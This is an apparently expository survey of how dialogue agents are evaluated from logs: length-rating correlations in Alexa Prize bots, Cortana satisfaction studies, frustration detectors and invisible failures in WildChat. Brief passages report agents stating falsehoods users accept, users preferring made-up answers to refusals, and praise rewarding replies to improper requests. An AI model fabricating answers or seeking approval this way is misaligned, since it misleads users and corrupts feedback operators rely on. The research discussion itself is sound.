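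Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, analysed the first competition on Amazon's behalf. They found a correlation of 0.81 between median conversation duration and user ratings, and concluded that duration gives insight into satisfaction. They noted that a conversation can also run long because the bot keeps misunderstanding, but judged from a random sample that this effect was negligible.

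The teams that studied their own bots found something very different. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) studied Alana, a finalist in the same competition, and found a correlation of 0.11, which they described as showing no relationship. With over 100,000 rated dialogues, an r of 0.11 is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

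Bowden, Juraska and colleagues (2019), in *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*, reported a correlation of 0.18 between conversation length and user ratings for SlugBot, a 2018 competitor, from over 10,000 conversations. They took this as a sign that users see longer conversations as more successful. Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019), in *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, found 0.095 over 5,044 rated conversations with another 2018 bot and called it no correlation. Marilyn Walker, the first author of the PARADISE paper, later applied its method to a bot called Athena. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, expected a strong correlation in their roughly 32,000 rated conversations and were surprised to find 0.134.

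| Study | Bot | What it compares | r between length and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Bots in the 2017 competition | Bots | 0.81 |
| Shalyminov and colleagues | Alana, 2017 | Single conversations | 0.11 |
| Bowden and colleagues | SlugBot, 2018 | Single conversations | 0.18 |
| Choi and colleagues | Emory University's bot, 2018 | Single conversations | 0.095 |
| Walker and colleagues | Athena, 2021 | Single conversations | 0.134 |

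The four small figures agree fairly well, even though they come from different bots and years. The large one, 0.81, almost certainly measures something different. Venkatesh and colleagues don't state the unit of their correlation, but they calculate median duration, error rate and the other measures for each bot. The correlation therefore appears to be across bots, meaning that bots with longer typical conversations tended to have higher ratings.

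### Why bots and single conversations give different answers

Both results can be true. Suppose bot A's conversations average 10 turns and 3.0 stars, bot B's average 20 turns and 3.5 stars, and users rate each bot's short and long conversations the same. Ranking the bots by average length then gives the same order as ranking them by average rating. But knowing that one of bot B's conversations lasted 30 turns and another lasted 10 doesn't help predict which one was rated higher.

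Averaging is part of the explanation. Individual ratings vary widely. SlugBot's had a mean of 3.09 and a standard deviation of 1.52, while the winning bot's mean that month was 3.56, so the gap between the two bots was less than a third of SlugBot's standard deviation. But with a thousand ratings, a bot's average is accurate to about a tenth of a star, because differences between generous and harsh raters average out. Averaging over many conversations also makes a bot's mean conversation length more accurate.

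In the Amazon analysis, Venkatesh and colleagues also used about 60,000 conversations to train a model that predicted the rating of each one. Its inputs included the duration, the number of turns, the words on both sides and the bot's response time, yet its predictions had a correlation of only 0.351 with the actual ratings. Duration alone is unlikely to have predicted the ratings any better.

A common cause could also explain the correlation between duration and ratings across bots. The rate of incoherent or inappropriate replies had a correlation of −0.88 with ratings, slightly stronger than that of duration. When a bot often gives such replies, people get annoyed and leave early, so its ratings and durations are both low. If so, conversation length would distinguish broken bots from working ones, which was useful in 2017, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between two working bots.

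The number of bots is also small. Amazon selected sixteen teams, and if the correlation covers sixteen bots, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.9. The correlation also has exceptions. SlugBot's median conversation in August 2018 lasted 144 seconds. The eventual winner had medians of 93 to 120 seconds in the last week of that month, yet its ratings were about half a star higher.

Operators mostly want to compare two versions of one agent, which is closer to comparing bots than to comparing conversations. *Athena 2.0* (Juraska, Bowden and colleagues, 2021) describes one such comparison. For 22 days, some users talked to a version of Athena that chose topics to suit them, and others to a version that used fixed rules. The personalised version had an average rating of 4.02 against 3.85, and its conversations averaged 38 turns against 35. Length and ratings agreed here, but the team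 counted only conversations of at least six turns in which the choice of topic could matter, so the comparison left out anyone who gave up within five turns.

Measuring conversation length in turns rather than minutes can also change the result. Bowden and colleagues compared SlugBot's activities and found that conversations with storytelling had the highest average rating, 3.62, compared with 3.20 for those with games. Users spent about 105 seconds on each activity, but this came to 8.5 turns for stories and 15.3 for games, because people say little while listening to a story. An analyst counting turns would have concluded that people preferred the games.

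### Two conversations of 41 turns

Walker and colleagues print parts of two conversations with Athena that each lasted 41 turns. One user rated the conversation 5 and the other rated it 1, but a measure based only on length would score them the same. In the first, the user talks about comic books, says Captain Marvel is "super empowering", and finds Athena's trivia funny. In the second, Athena asks whether the user has seen any of Eddie Murphy's films and then whether they have seen *Black Panther*, and the user says no both times. Athena recites facts about *Black Panther* anyway, and the user says "I don't care" twice. Both users were undergraduates at the team's university, because Amazon's rules kept real customers' conversations private. A member of the public might have ended the second conversation sooner.

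Despite this, the paper concludes that length may be the more reliable measure for training dialogue systems, because models could predict it better than they could predict ratings. The abstract reports an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.865 for length and 0.136 for ratings.

Predicting length accurately doesn't show that length measures quality. An analyst could predict how long calls to a bank last from the time callers spend on hold, but that wouldn't make the long calls good ones. A high R² means that length follows regular patterns in the features the model uses. The correlation of 0.134 is the evidence on whether length reflects what users thought of the conversation.

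The high R² is also open to doubt. Walker and colleagues tried to keep length out of the inputs by using medians and shares instead of counts, but a share can still reveal length. Something that happens exactly once per conversation, such as the user giving their name, makes up a tenth of a ten-turn conversation and a fortieth of a forty-turn one. A flexible model can recover the number of turns from such fractions.

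The results are consistent with this. Using only features that any bot would have, a linear regression reached an R² of 0.179, while a random forest, which can divide the inputs into much finer ranges, reached 0.862. The team tested for leaks by removing up to three features at a time from a related model, whose R² never fell below 0.74. That test can't rule out a leak, because the remaining shares were still divided by the same number of turns. The random forest may also have found real patterns that a linear regression misses.

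The paper also argues that Alexa users are volunteers, so they talk at length only if they are engaged. This repeats the revealed-preference argument, and the student who sat through *Black Panther* is a counterexample.

Shalyminov and colleagues offer better evidence for length. Alana generated several candidate replies and picked one, and they trained two versions of the picker, one on conversations with high and low ratings and the other on long and short conversations. They then tested how often each version ranked a reply that a user had praised, with words like "that's pretty cool", above a randomly drawn reply. With equal amounts of training data, the version trained on ratings did so 84.7% of the time and the version trained on length 82.4%. Unrated conversations also have a length, so the length version could be trained on more data, and it then reached 87%.

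So length contains some information about which replies people like, and a large enough dataset can reveal it. The test probably favours length, however. The number of turns containing praise correlated with conversation length at 0.67, so most of the praised replies probably came from long conversations, which the length version had learned to recognise. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer conversations have more room for both praise and criticism. The number of turns with negative feedback correlated with length at 0.49. Before training, the team also removed the longest 5% of conversations, some of which were long because users kept repeating themselves.

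### Who gives ratings, and what they mean

All of these comparisons treat the rating as the truth, but most users don't give one. Juraska and colleagues put the share of Athena's users who did at about 20%, and users rated fewer than half of Alana's conversations. If people who quit in irritation also skip the rating, the data will lack short, bad conversations, which would make length look less useful than it is. If it is mostly contented users who skip it, the bias could go the other way. Walker and colleagues considered using their model to fill in the missing ratings but decided that its predictions weren't good enough.

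Juraska and colleagues say that users often start the bot by accident, which produces many conversations of one or two turns, and that some of these users still leave a rating. In Athena's data, about 5,000 conversations contained only the greeting, and every one had a rating of 1. Including these conversations strengthens the correlation between length and rating, but only because accidental users leave at once and give low scores. The Athena team therefore trained its models only on conversations of at least five turns.

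The same rating can also mean different things. Choi and colleagues took 20 written comments from users at each rating level and had one person judge whether the writer was satisfied:

| Rating | Share of comments that expressed dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 15% |

Two in five of these users were unhappy despite giving a rating of 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and fewer than 1% of the people who rated the bot wrote anything, so those who did may have been unusually critical. Choi and colleagues dealt with the problem by counting users as satisfied only if they gave a 4 or 5.

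Ratings also depend on who gives them and what they are judging. In the Amazon data, the average rating was 3.0 among all users, 2.8 among people who had talked to the same bot at least twice, and 2.4 among over 2,000 users whom Amazon recruited to judge how engaging the bots were. The three groups largely agreed on which bots were better, with correlations above 0.9, so ratings are more useful for ranking bots than as absolute scores.

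The 2.8 is also a small reason for caution about return rates, since these repeat users were less enthusiastic than the average user. However, Amazon assigned the bots at random, so people could choose to chat again but not which bot they got. The competition therefore provides little evidence on whether a high rating predicts a return to the same agent.

Noise in ratings lowers correlations, so length could track users' real opinions more closely than the correlation of 0.134 suggests. Walker and colleagues' best model explained 13.5% of the variation in Athena's ratings from features of the conversation, so at least that much isn't noise. Even if all the rest were noise unrelated to length, the correlation between length and real opinion would be only 0.134 ÷ √0.135, or about 0.36, and length would explain about 13% of the differences in opinion.

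A correlation coefficient can also understate a curved relationship. If ratings rise over the first 20 turns and then fall once the bot has nothing new to say, r could be close to zero even though ratings depend strongly on length.

### Assistants that carry out tasks

People use assistants such as Siri and Microsoft's Cortana mostly to get something done, so researchers can compare the log with a known goal as well as with the user's rating. In *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues (2015) gave 60 student interns ten tasks each on a phone with Cortana, such as texting a contact about being late for a meeting or looking up an exchange rate. The researchers read the tasks aloud because people in a pilot study had repeated the written descriptions to the phone. After each task, the participants answered questions about how it had gone.

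Participants could stop when they had reached the goal or when they were frustrated and wanted to give up. In a log, both cases look the same because the requests end. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked at what came before the end. They sorted each step into general types, such as giving a command, selecting an option or confirming, and trained a model on the order of the steps, along with clicks and the sound of the user's voice. They report that the model could accurately tell satisfactory sessions from unsatisfactory ones. However, the participants were interns doing set tasks in a quiet room, and they may have been more patient than people in everyday situations, such as texting from a traffic jam.

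Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) extended this work in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* and found that satisfaction depends on different things in different tasks. For a phone call, it depends on whether the call goes through, and for planning a night out, mostly on how much effort the task takes. Satisfaction with the whole task also couldn't be reduced to satisfaction with the separate requests. Someone looking for a hotel in Chicago might get a good answer about the weather and a good list of hotels, then have to start again because the assistant didn't retain the city.

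A single set of PARADISE-style weights would therefore fit an assistant badly, because the right weight for length depends on the request. In a sample of 70,000 Cortana sessions from April 2014, Jiang and colleagues found that 48% of requests were for tasks such as calls, alarms, directions and the weather, 31% were web searches and 21% were chat. Average session length combines all three, so it could rise because alarms had become harder to set or because chat had become more entertaining.

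Kiseleva and colleagues also describe "good abandonment", a term from research on web search. For example, a user asks Cortana whether they need a jacket tomorrow, reads the forecast on the screen, and puts the phone away without clicking anything, saying thanks or making another request. By the usual definition this session was abandoned, even though the user got the answer they needed. On a phone, touch signals can supply some of the missing evidence. Choi and colleagues cite this study and the same group's *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016) as showing that these signals greatly improve predictions of satisfaction.

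Behaviour improved predictions less in Choi and colleagues' own work on their socialbot. A model that used only the words of the conversation correctly predicted whether the user would be satisfied in 70.9% of conversations. Adding spelling patterns and behaviour, such as the length of the user's pauses, raised this to 73.1%, a difference of about two conversations in a test set of 93. In a separate analysis of behaviour alone, the user's longest pause was one of the strongest signals. A user who doesn't understand a reply takes longer to answer it, and neither the number of turns nor the return rate reflects that delay.

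These results apply only partly to language-model chatbots. ChatGPT's mix of tasks is even wider than Cortana's, since a user may want a joke, a train time or a working program, and a single reply can do what once took a dozen turns. The link between behaviour and stated opinion still seems weak, however, since in PRISM-X the model people said they preferred was usually not the one their behaviour favoured.

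## Detecting frustration, and the failures that users do not show

Conversation length and return rate describe whole visits, so an operator can't use them to identify which reply went wrong. To do that, analysts look at what users do right after a reply. They may be looking for dissatisfaction, the user's judgement that a reply didn't meet their need, or frustration, the annoyance that may follow repeated or serious failures. Users can be dissatisfied or frustrated without saying so.

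### Signals and their innocent readings

| What the user does | Why it may mean failure | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The agent misunderstood it | The user thought of a better wording |
| Corrects the agent | The reply was wrong | The user left something out, or has changed their mind |
| Repeats the request | The agent ignored it | The user wants more of the same |
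| Complains | The reply was poor | The reply was right and the user is mistaken |
| Insults the agent or swears | The agent has made the user angry | The user is joking, or swearing at their own code |
| Asks for a human | The agent can't help | The user always prefers to talk to a person |
| Suddenly writes very little | The user is losing patience | A short command is enough |
| Quits | The user has given up | The user has what they came for |

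Even an open complaint needs some interpretation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' chat logs, found that messages like "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop. But in one of its examples, the student thought ChatGPT was wrong because a friend had scored 84 out of 100, and the friend's score doesn't settle who was right. *WildFeedback* (2024) sorted users' dissatisfaction by cause and attributed just under 5% of it to unrealistic expectations.

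Users' corrections often reflect their own preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good. The researchers used a language model to classify whether negative feedback from real chats would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model classified 47.9% of cases as applying to anyone, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its classifications. So about half of this negative feedback may show little about the agent's general quality.

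The measured rate of negative feedback depends heavily on how it is defined. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward, and most of this feedback was negative. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* classed only about a quarter of turns in its logs as repairs or reformulations. Liu and colleagues count requests for something missing from the last reply as feedback, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", but another researcher could reasonably treat that request as the next step in the task.

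Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for not refusing an improper request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A company that trains its agent on positive reactions would also reward those replies.

### Keywords, classifiers and language-model judges

The simplest detector is a list of words. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration. Futurism's *Rage Counter* reports that it looks for strings such as "wtf" and "ffs". Such a scan takes very little computation, and an operator with enough users might learn something from a sudden rise in swearing,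 but it misses frustrated users who stay polite.

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, measured how much frustration a word list misses. Their company runs an automated agent that books appointments and transfers people to the right department. They took 555 conversations from one week, all from two stages where users often get annoyed, and three colleagues marked each conversation as frustrated or not. The three agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), and the team resolved the disagreements by hand. About a third of the conversations were finally labelled frustrated.

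They then compared several detectors. Precision is the share of flagged conversations in which the user is frustrated, and recall is the share of conversations with a frustrated user that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment classifier, whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Sentiment classifier, last message only | 51% | 58% |
| Classifier using repetition, length and similar features | 78% | 46% |
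| GPT-4o, without examples | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with two examples | 92% | 66% |

The keyword list, which the company was using, consisted mainly of swear words, insults and openly negative words. With a recall of 1%, it caught one or two of roughly 180 conversations, so its perfect precision means little.

The sentiment classifier had learned from labelled examples to separate positive from negative text. When given whole conversations, it flagged nearly all of them, partly because it counted the agent's own apologies ("I'm sorry") as negative feeling. Giving it only the user's last message solved that problem but left out the earlier attempts that had annoyed the user. Models trained to recognise emotions overreacted to "uh" and "ah".

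The fourth detector used features such as how similar each message was to the one before, rather than emotion. This worked better because frustrated users mostly repeated themselves. They wrote or spoke about three words at a time, which left little room for emotional language. In EmoWOZ, a widely used set of laboratory dialogs, the average was nearly 11 words, and people repeated themselves about a quarter as often. They also almost never asked for a human, which the company's real users did frequently. A detector tuned on laboratory dialogs would therefore have had few examples of repetition or requests for a human, both of which are useful signals.

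A language-model judge needs no training examples. The analyst writes a prompt that describes frustration, adds the conversation and asks whether the user was frustrated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did this far better than the older methods. Adding two examples to the prompt reduced false alarms but made it miss a third of the frustrated conversations. Its overall score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it was given only the user's last message.

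None of the detectors dealt well with long negotiations over appointment times. If the agent offers Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and the user answers "no" each time, the user may just be busy. The prompt included a warning to expect some back and forth, but these negotiations still caused many false alarms.

Detection is harder in open-ended chat. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, whole conversations and asked it to find every message containing feedback. Its precision was 61% and its recall was 36%. On an easier test, where every message contained feedback, its recall was 69% and its precision was 100%, because false alarms were impossible. Published figures for detectors can therefore look very good simply because the test contained few messages without feedback.

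### Reading the user's next message

All these methods assume that the user's words help an outsider judge the agent's reply. Eskenazi and colleagues tested this in a 2019 paper, using what they called next-turn user feedback. They took 30 replies from each of four collections of dialogs and rated each one twice, from 1 to 5, for how satisfied the user would be. One rating used only the earlier conversation and the reply, and the other also used the user's next message. The table gives the agreement among the four raters, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people.

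| Dialogs | Without the next message | With the next message |
|---|---|---|
| Bus information | 0.359 | 0.616 |
| Restaurant search | 0.487 | 0.593 |
| Written everyday conversations | 0.196 | 0.287 |
| Telephone conversations between people | 0.172 | 0.348 |

Agreement rose in all four collections when raters could see the user's next message, most for the bus line. Without it, raters tended to be too generous, scoring the reply higher in 35% of cases and lower in 18.6%. Suppose a caller says "Forbes and Murray" and the agent answers, "ok, leaving from Forbes and Shady". A rater might approve of that answer because it fits the topic, until they see the caller object.

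This is good evidence that seeing the next message makes raters more consistent, but not that it makes their ratings more accurate. The four raters also wrote the paper, and nobody asked the users what they thought. In one example, someone asks how hard a climb will be and is told that it is very difficult, with few places to put hands and feet. The next message is "What did you do last week?" The raters lowered the score from 5 to 3 because the speaker seemed uninterested, although people also change the subject once they have their answer. In another, the bus agent gives an irrelevant example of what callers can say, and the caller replies with a street name. The raters raised the score from 2 to 5, which seems generous, since the caller may just have been persevering.

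Eskenazi and colleagues then trained simple models to predict the raters' scores for the bus line. A model given only the user's next message predicted the right score on the five-point scale 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% given only the agent's reply and 65.8% given both. The researchers suggested that a single satisfaction model might work for any agent if it used only the user's next message. But the model was trained to reproduce what raters inferred from that message, so it is not very surprising that the message was the most useful input.

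### When users label their own dissatisfaction

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, relied on users' own reports instead. They took an existing set of ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a model could tell from a user's next message whether the previous reply had been marked. The English data has 824 user messages from 107 conversations, and 147 of those messages (17.8%) followed a marked reply.

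Their measure is the area under the precision–recall curve. A detector gives each message a score, and the analyst chooses the threshold at which a message is flagged. A lower threshold catches more dissatisfied users but usually brings more false alarms. The area summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect detector would get 100%, and one that guessed at random would get 17.8%.

The best detector, a small language model that the team had trained on part of the data, scored about 33%. GPT-5.1, without such training, scored about 26% when given only the user's message. Adding the agent's reply reduced this to about 20%, barely better than guessing. In one case, the agent had explained how to build a search function, and the user's next message was just the name of another function, "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 classified the abrupt change as dissatisfaction, but the user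 was content.

Even the 33% may overstate how well the method works. The small model got 32% from the agent's reply alone, so the user's message added very little. The team also split the data by message instead of by conversation, so the model could train on some messages from a conversation and be tested on others. It might have learned to associate certain topics or people with dissatisfaction. The test sets were small too, with around 45 dissatisfied messages each.

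Some of the messages that followed a reply marked as dissatisfying look ordinary. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote "SHORTER". Another asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". In the team's Japanese data, a user told the agent that it had the wrong programme and that they meant the one now on television. Most readers would call that a clear correction, but the user hadn't marked the previous reply as dissatisfying.

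These results fall well short of GPT-4o's success on the booking agent. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, since Hernandez Caralt and colleagues used whole conversations and a much more frustrated group of users. But part of the gap probably comes from who supplied the labels. A human outsider and a language model rely on the same cues in the same text, so they can agree with each other and both be wrong about the user.

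Outside judges don't always agree with each other, either. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about OpenAI's study of the same name, reports a kappa of 0.13 among the people who judged interaction quality in the study's validation sample.

Users' own reports are also imperfect, because people differ in what they mark as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues found nearly identical messages with opposite labels. Self-reports are still the better standard for how users felt, but a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so an expert who checks the facts is a better judge of whether the agent was right.

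Some signs of frustration in speech are in the tone of voice, so an operator that stores only transcripts loses them. Language models can miss these signs even when given the audio. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, used synthetic voices to read 353 tasks aloud in a neutral and a mildly frustrated tone. When the words were neutral, none of eight language models that take audio directly labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated clips as frustrated. Human listeners did better, judging 65.3% of excerpts correctly when guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models could recognise strong anger performed by actors, so the difficulty seems to be subtle annoyance.

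### Why the number of flags barely moves

Frustration is usually rare, which makes a detector's output hard to interpret. Suppose users send 10,000 messages and 5% of them, or 500, come from frustrated users. A detector with 60% recall flags 300 of these. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500 messages, or 475. Only 39% of its 775 flags are correct.

Now suppose the operator improves the agent and the number of frustrated messages halves to 250. The detector correctly flags 150 of them and wrongly flags about 488 of the other 9,750 messages. The total is about 638 flags, only 18% fewer than before, so a manager looking at the dashboard would greatly underestimate the improvement.

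A detector can do well in a test and badly in use because its precision falls when frustration is rarer. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had 96% recall and 75% precision on the booking agent when given two examples. It raised false alarms on 16% of the conversations without frustration, which is tolerable when a third of conversations involve frustration. If only 5% of 10,000 conversations did, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give 480 correct flags and 1,520 false ones, and precision would drop to 24%.

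An operator that knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, this gives (0.0775 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.05, the correct rate. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. An operator who thought the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5% would estimate that 6.7% of messages showed frustration.

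The detector's error rates can also change when the agent changes. Suppose the improved version offers people more appointment times, so satisfied users say "no" more often and the false-alarm rate rises to 6.5%. The detector would then raise about 784 flags, slightly more than before, even though frustration had halved. To trust a comparison between two versions, an operator would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged messages from each.

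### Failures without a complaint

A perfect frustration detector would still miss users who don't realise anything is wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count these cases. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, and had language models look for failures. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the agent, showing frustration or repeating the request, and as invisible otherwise.

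The models labelled 62,557 conversations, or 63%, as containing a failure. The failures were invisible in 79% of these conversations, visible in 12%, and mixed in 9%, where the user noticed some problems but not others. If these figures are right, an operator who relied on complaints would miss most failures.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into types. The most common was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without reaching the goal or saying that anything is wrong. The next most common were the "silent mismatch", in which the agent answers a slightly different question and neither side notices, and the "confidence trap", in which the agent states something false and the user accepts it. Each of the three was more common than all the visible failures combined.

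It makes sense that people rarely complain about confident errors. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers but preferred made-up answers to refusals. If other users behave the same way, an agent that guesses will draw fewer complaints than one that admits it doesn't know.

However, the 79% figure is partly a result of how people use WildChat. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log contains no reaction to the agent's reply and any failure counts as invisible. Among conversations with more than one turn, half of the failures were invisible. This figure is more informative because these users wrote something after the agent replied.

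The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also tested newer models. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and older GPT-4.1 answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original replies and under 10% for the newer models. Potts and Sudhof say the vast majority of failures stayed invisible, but no user read the new replies, so nobody could have complained about them. The experiment is evidence that failures have become rarer, but it can't show whether users now notice a larger share of them.

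### Are the labels right?

The count depends on labels produced by language models. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "user corrects the AI" or "factual error". Claude Opus 4.6 was then given a short report of those tags, without the conversation, and labelled whether there had been a failure and of what type. Potts and Sudhof defend using models as practical, since the conversations include difficult code, specialist questions and several languages, and checking even one carefully can take a person a lot of research.

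To test the labels, they compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. When both models read the same summary of each conversation, they agreed well on whether a failure had occurred and whether it was visible, with a kappa of 0.84. When each model read the conversation itself, kappa fell to 0.62. For the walkaway, the most common type, it fell from 0.81 to 0.16, and the two models gave the same verdict only 49% of the time. The high agreement therefore mostly shows that the models drew the same conclusions from the same summary, and is little evidence that the summary was right.

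Walkaways are hard to judge because users often leave silently after getting what they wanted, as in the good abandonment that Kiseleva and colleagues described for Cortana. A walkaway requires an unmet goal, but the labeller has to infer the goal from the user's request and the agent's reply. Hicke and Tomlinson's two human readers often disagreed when they tried something similar.

Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, an Amazon system for tracing an agent's errors to their cause, list abandonment alongside a thumbs-down as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction. They tested the system on 75 invented conversations, 60 of which contained a planted fault, so the test can't show how often real users leave satisfied. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues chose not to use hang-ups as labels because people also hang up for reasons unrelated to frustration. That seems safer unless the log has independent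 evidence, such as a completed booking.

Language models can also miss failures that users notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took replies that users had criticised and had a model revise each one twice, once with the user's criticism and once without. They looked only at cases where the revision with the criticism had fixed the problem and the other had not. A stronger model, asked to choose the better revision, picked the fixed one 34% of the time when a large model had written the revisions and 54% when a small one had. It could also declare a tie, so these figures are somewhat less bad than they would be if it had to pick one of the two.

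This test has a weakness, because another model decided which revisions counted as fixed, and it agreed poorly with human checkers on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on a second set, in which the team had planted errors in good replies. On that set, the judge chose correctly 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. Judges also did worse on problems they couldn't have fixed themselves. In the test of newer models, Opus 4.6 labelled its own replies and those of similar models, so it may have overlooked errors it was inclined to make itself. If so, the true failure rate would be higher than the labelled rate.

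So the labels could count satisfied users as failures and also miss real errors. The broad conclusion would hold even with many mistakes of the first kind. If half of the 49,368 invisible failures were really successes, 65% of the remaining failures would still be invisible. The 63% failure rate is much less secure, because the same correction would lower it to 38%.

### Skilled users complain more

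Whether a failure becomes visible also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, after removing two large groups of near-identical prompts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, and they labelled failures as before.

| | Most skilled | Least skilled |
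|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The skilled users had more failures mainly, it seems, because they attempted harder tasks. In a statistical model that held task complexity and conversation length constant, more skilled users succeeded more often. They were also more likely to notice a problem and partly recover from it, while the least skilled tended to accept whatever they got. Multiplying the reported figures gives an invisible failure in about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations, compared with 14% for the most skilled.

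Some of this link between users' skill and visible failures comes from the method. Sonnet 4.5 rated skill from the same conversations in which the failures occurred, and it counted refining the agent's work as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of skill. A user who objects to a bad reply therefore makes the failure visible and is also likely to be rated as skilled. A better test would measure each person's skill in one set of conversations and their reactions to failure in another.

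Even so, the difference is large enough to distort a complaint rate. On these figures, a conversation with a highly skilled user is about 13 times as likely to contain a visible failure as one with a minimally skilled user, but less than three times as likely to contain any failure. If an agent had only these two kinds of user, and the skilled users' share of conversations grew from 10% to 20%, the rate of visible failures would rise by about 55% and the rate of all failures by 14%, with no change to the agent.

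## What large logs show about who stays and who returns

A change in who uses an agent can distort average conversation length, as it does a complaint rate. The figures below are invented for a chatbot with casual and heavy users who each have one conversation a month.

| | Users, month one | Average turns | Users, month two | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
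| Heavy | 100 | 30 | 100 | 28 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 6.6 | 500 | 8.4 |

The overall average rose by 27% because the mix of users changed when half of them left, even though conversations got shorter in both groups. Statisticians call this a composition effect. An analyst can remove it by applying month one's mix of users to month two's conversation lengths, which gives 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 28 = 5.95 turns. Shorter conversations therefore lowered the average by 0.65 turns, and the loss of casual users raised it by 2.45.

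The example is also subject to survivorship bias, because the later data come only from people who stayed. If dissatisfied users leave, the averages can improve even if the agent hasn't changed.

The correction works only if the analyst assigns users to fixed groups in advance. If "heavy" means heavy in the current month, a heavy user who loses interest moves into the casual group, and the decline does not show in the heavy group's average.

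### New users and Copilot's averages

Bing Copilot's conversations grew during 2024 because new users changed the mix of people using it, rather than because existing users left. Hicke and Tomlinson divided the active days of each of 11,905 users into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Most people had barely changed, and those active on 11 to 25 days sent slightly fewer messages per conversation in the last quarter.

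The growth came from newcomers. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who joined later had longer conversations than those who joined earlier. Established users had the same product and hardly changed, so improvements to it could explain the difference only if habit kept established users from responding to them.

Heavy users also differed from light users early on, so experience doesn't explain most of the gap between them. The complexity of a typical user's messages rose by 6–10% over their time with Copilot. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that these are averages, so the figures could hide people who changed in opposite directions.

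The way researchers sample users has a similar effect. Hicke and Tomlinson included about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and a similar number with 50 or more, so heavy users made up a much larger share of the sample than they normally would. Conversations in this sample average 6.0 messages, compared with about 4.6 in the random daily samples from the same product and months.

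### Habits that form in the first sessions

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* reaches a similar conclusion about habits from 139,535 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users. The researchers separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". They then used a language model to turn each wording into a list of numbers, so they could measure how far apart any two wordings were.

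Long-term users kept bringing new tasks but soon settled into a few ways of wording them. Curves fitted to the data give about 14 kinds of task after 20 sessions but only three or four kinds of wording, and most of the variety in wording appeared within the first five sessions. The narrowing disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, so it wasn't just a result of having more sessions to compare.

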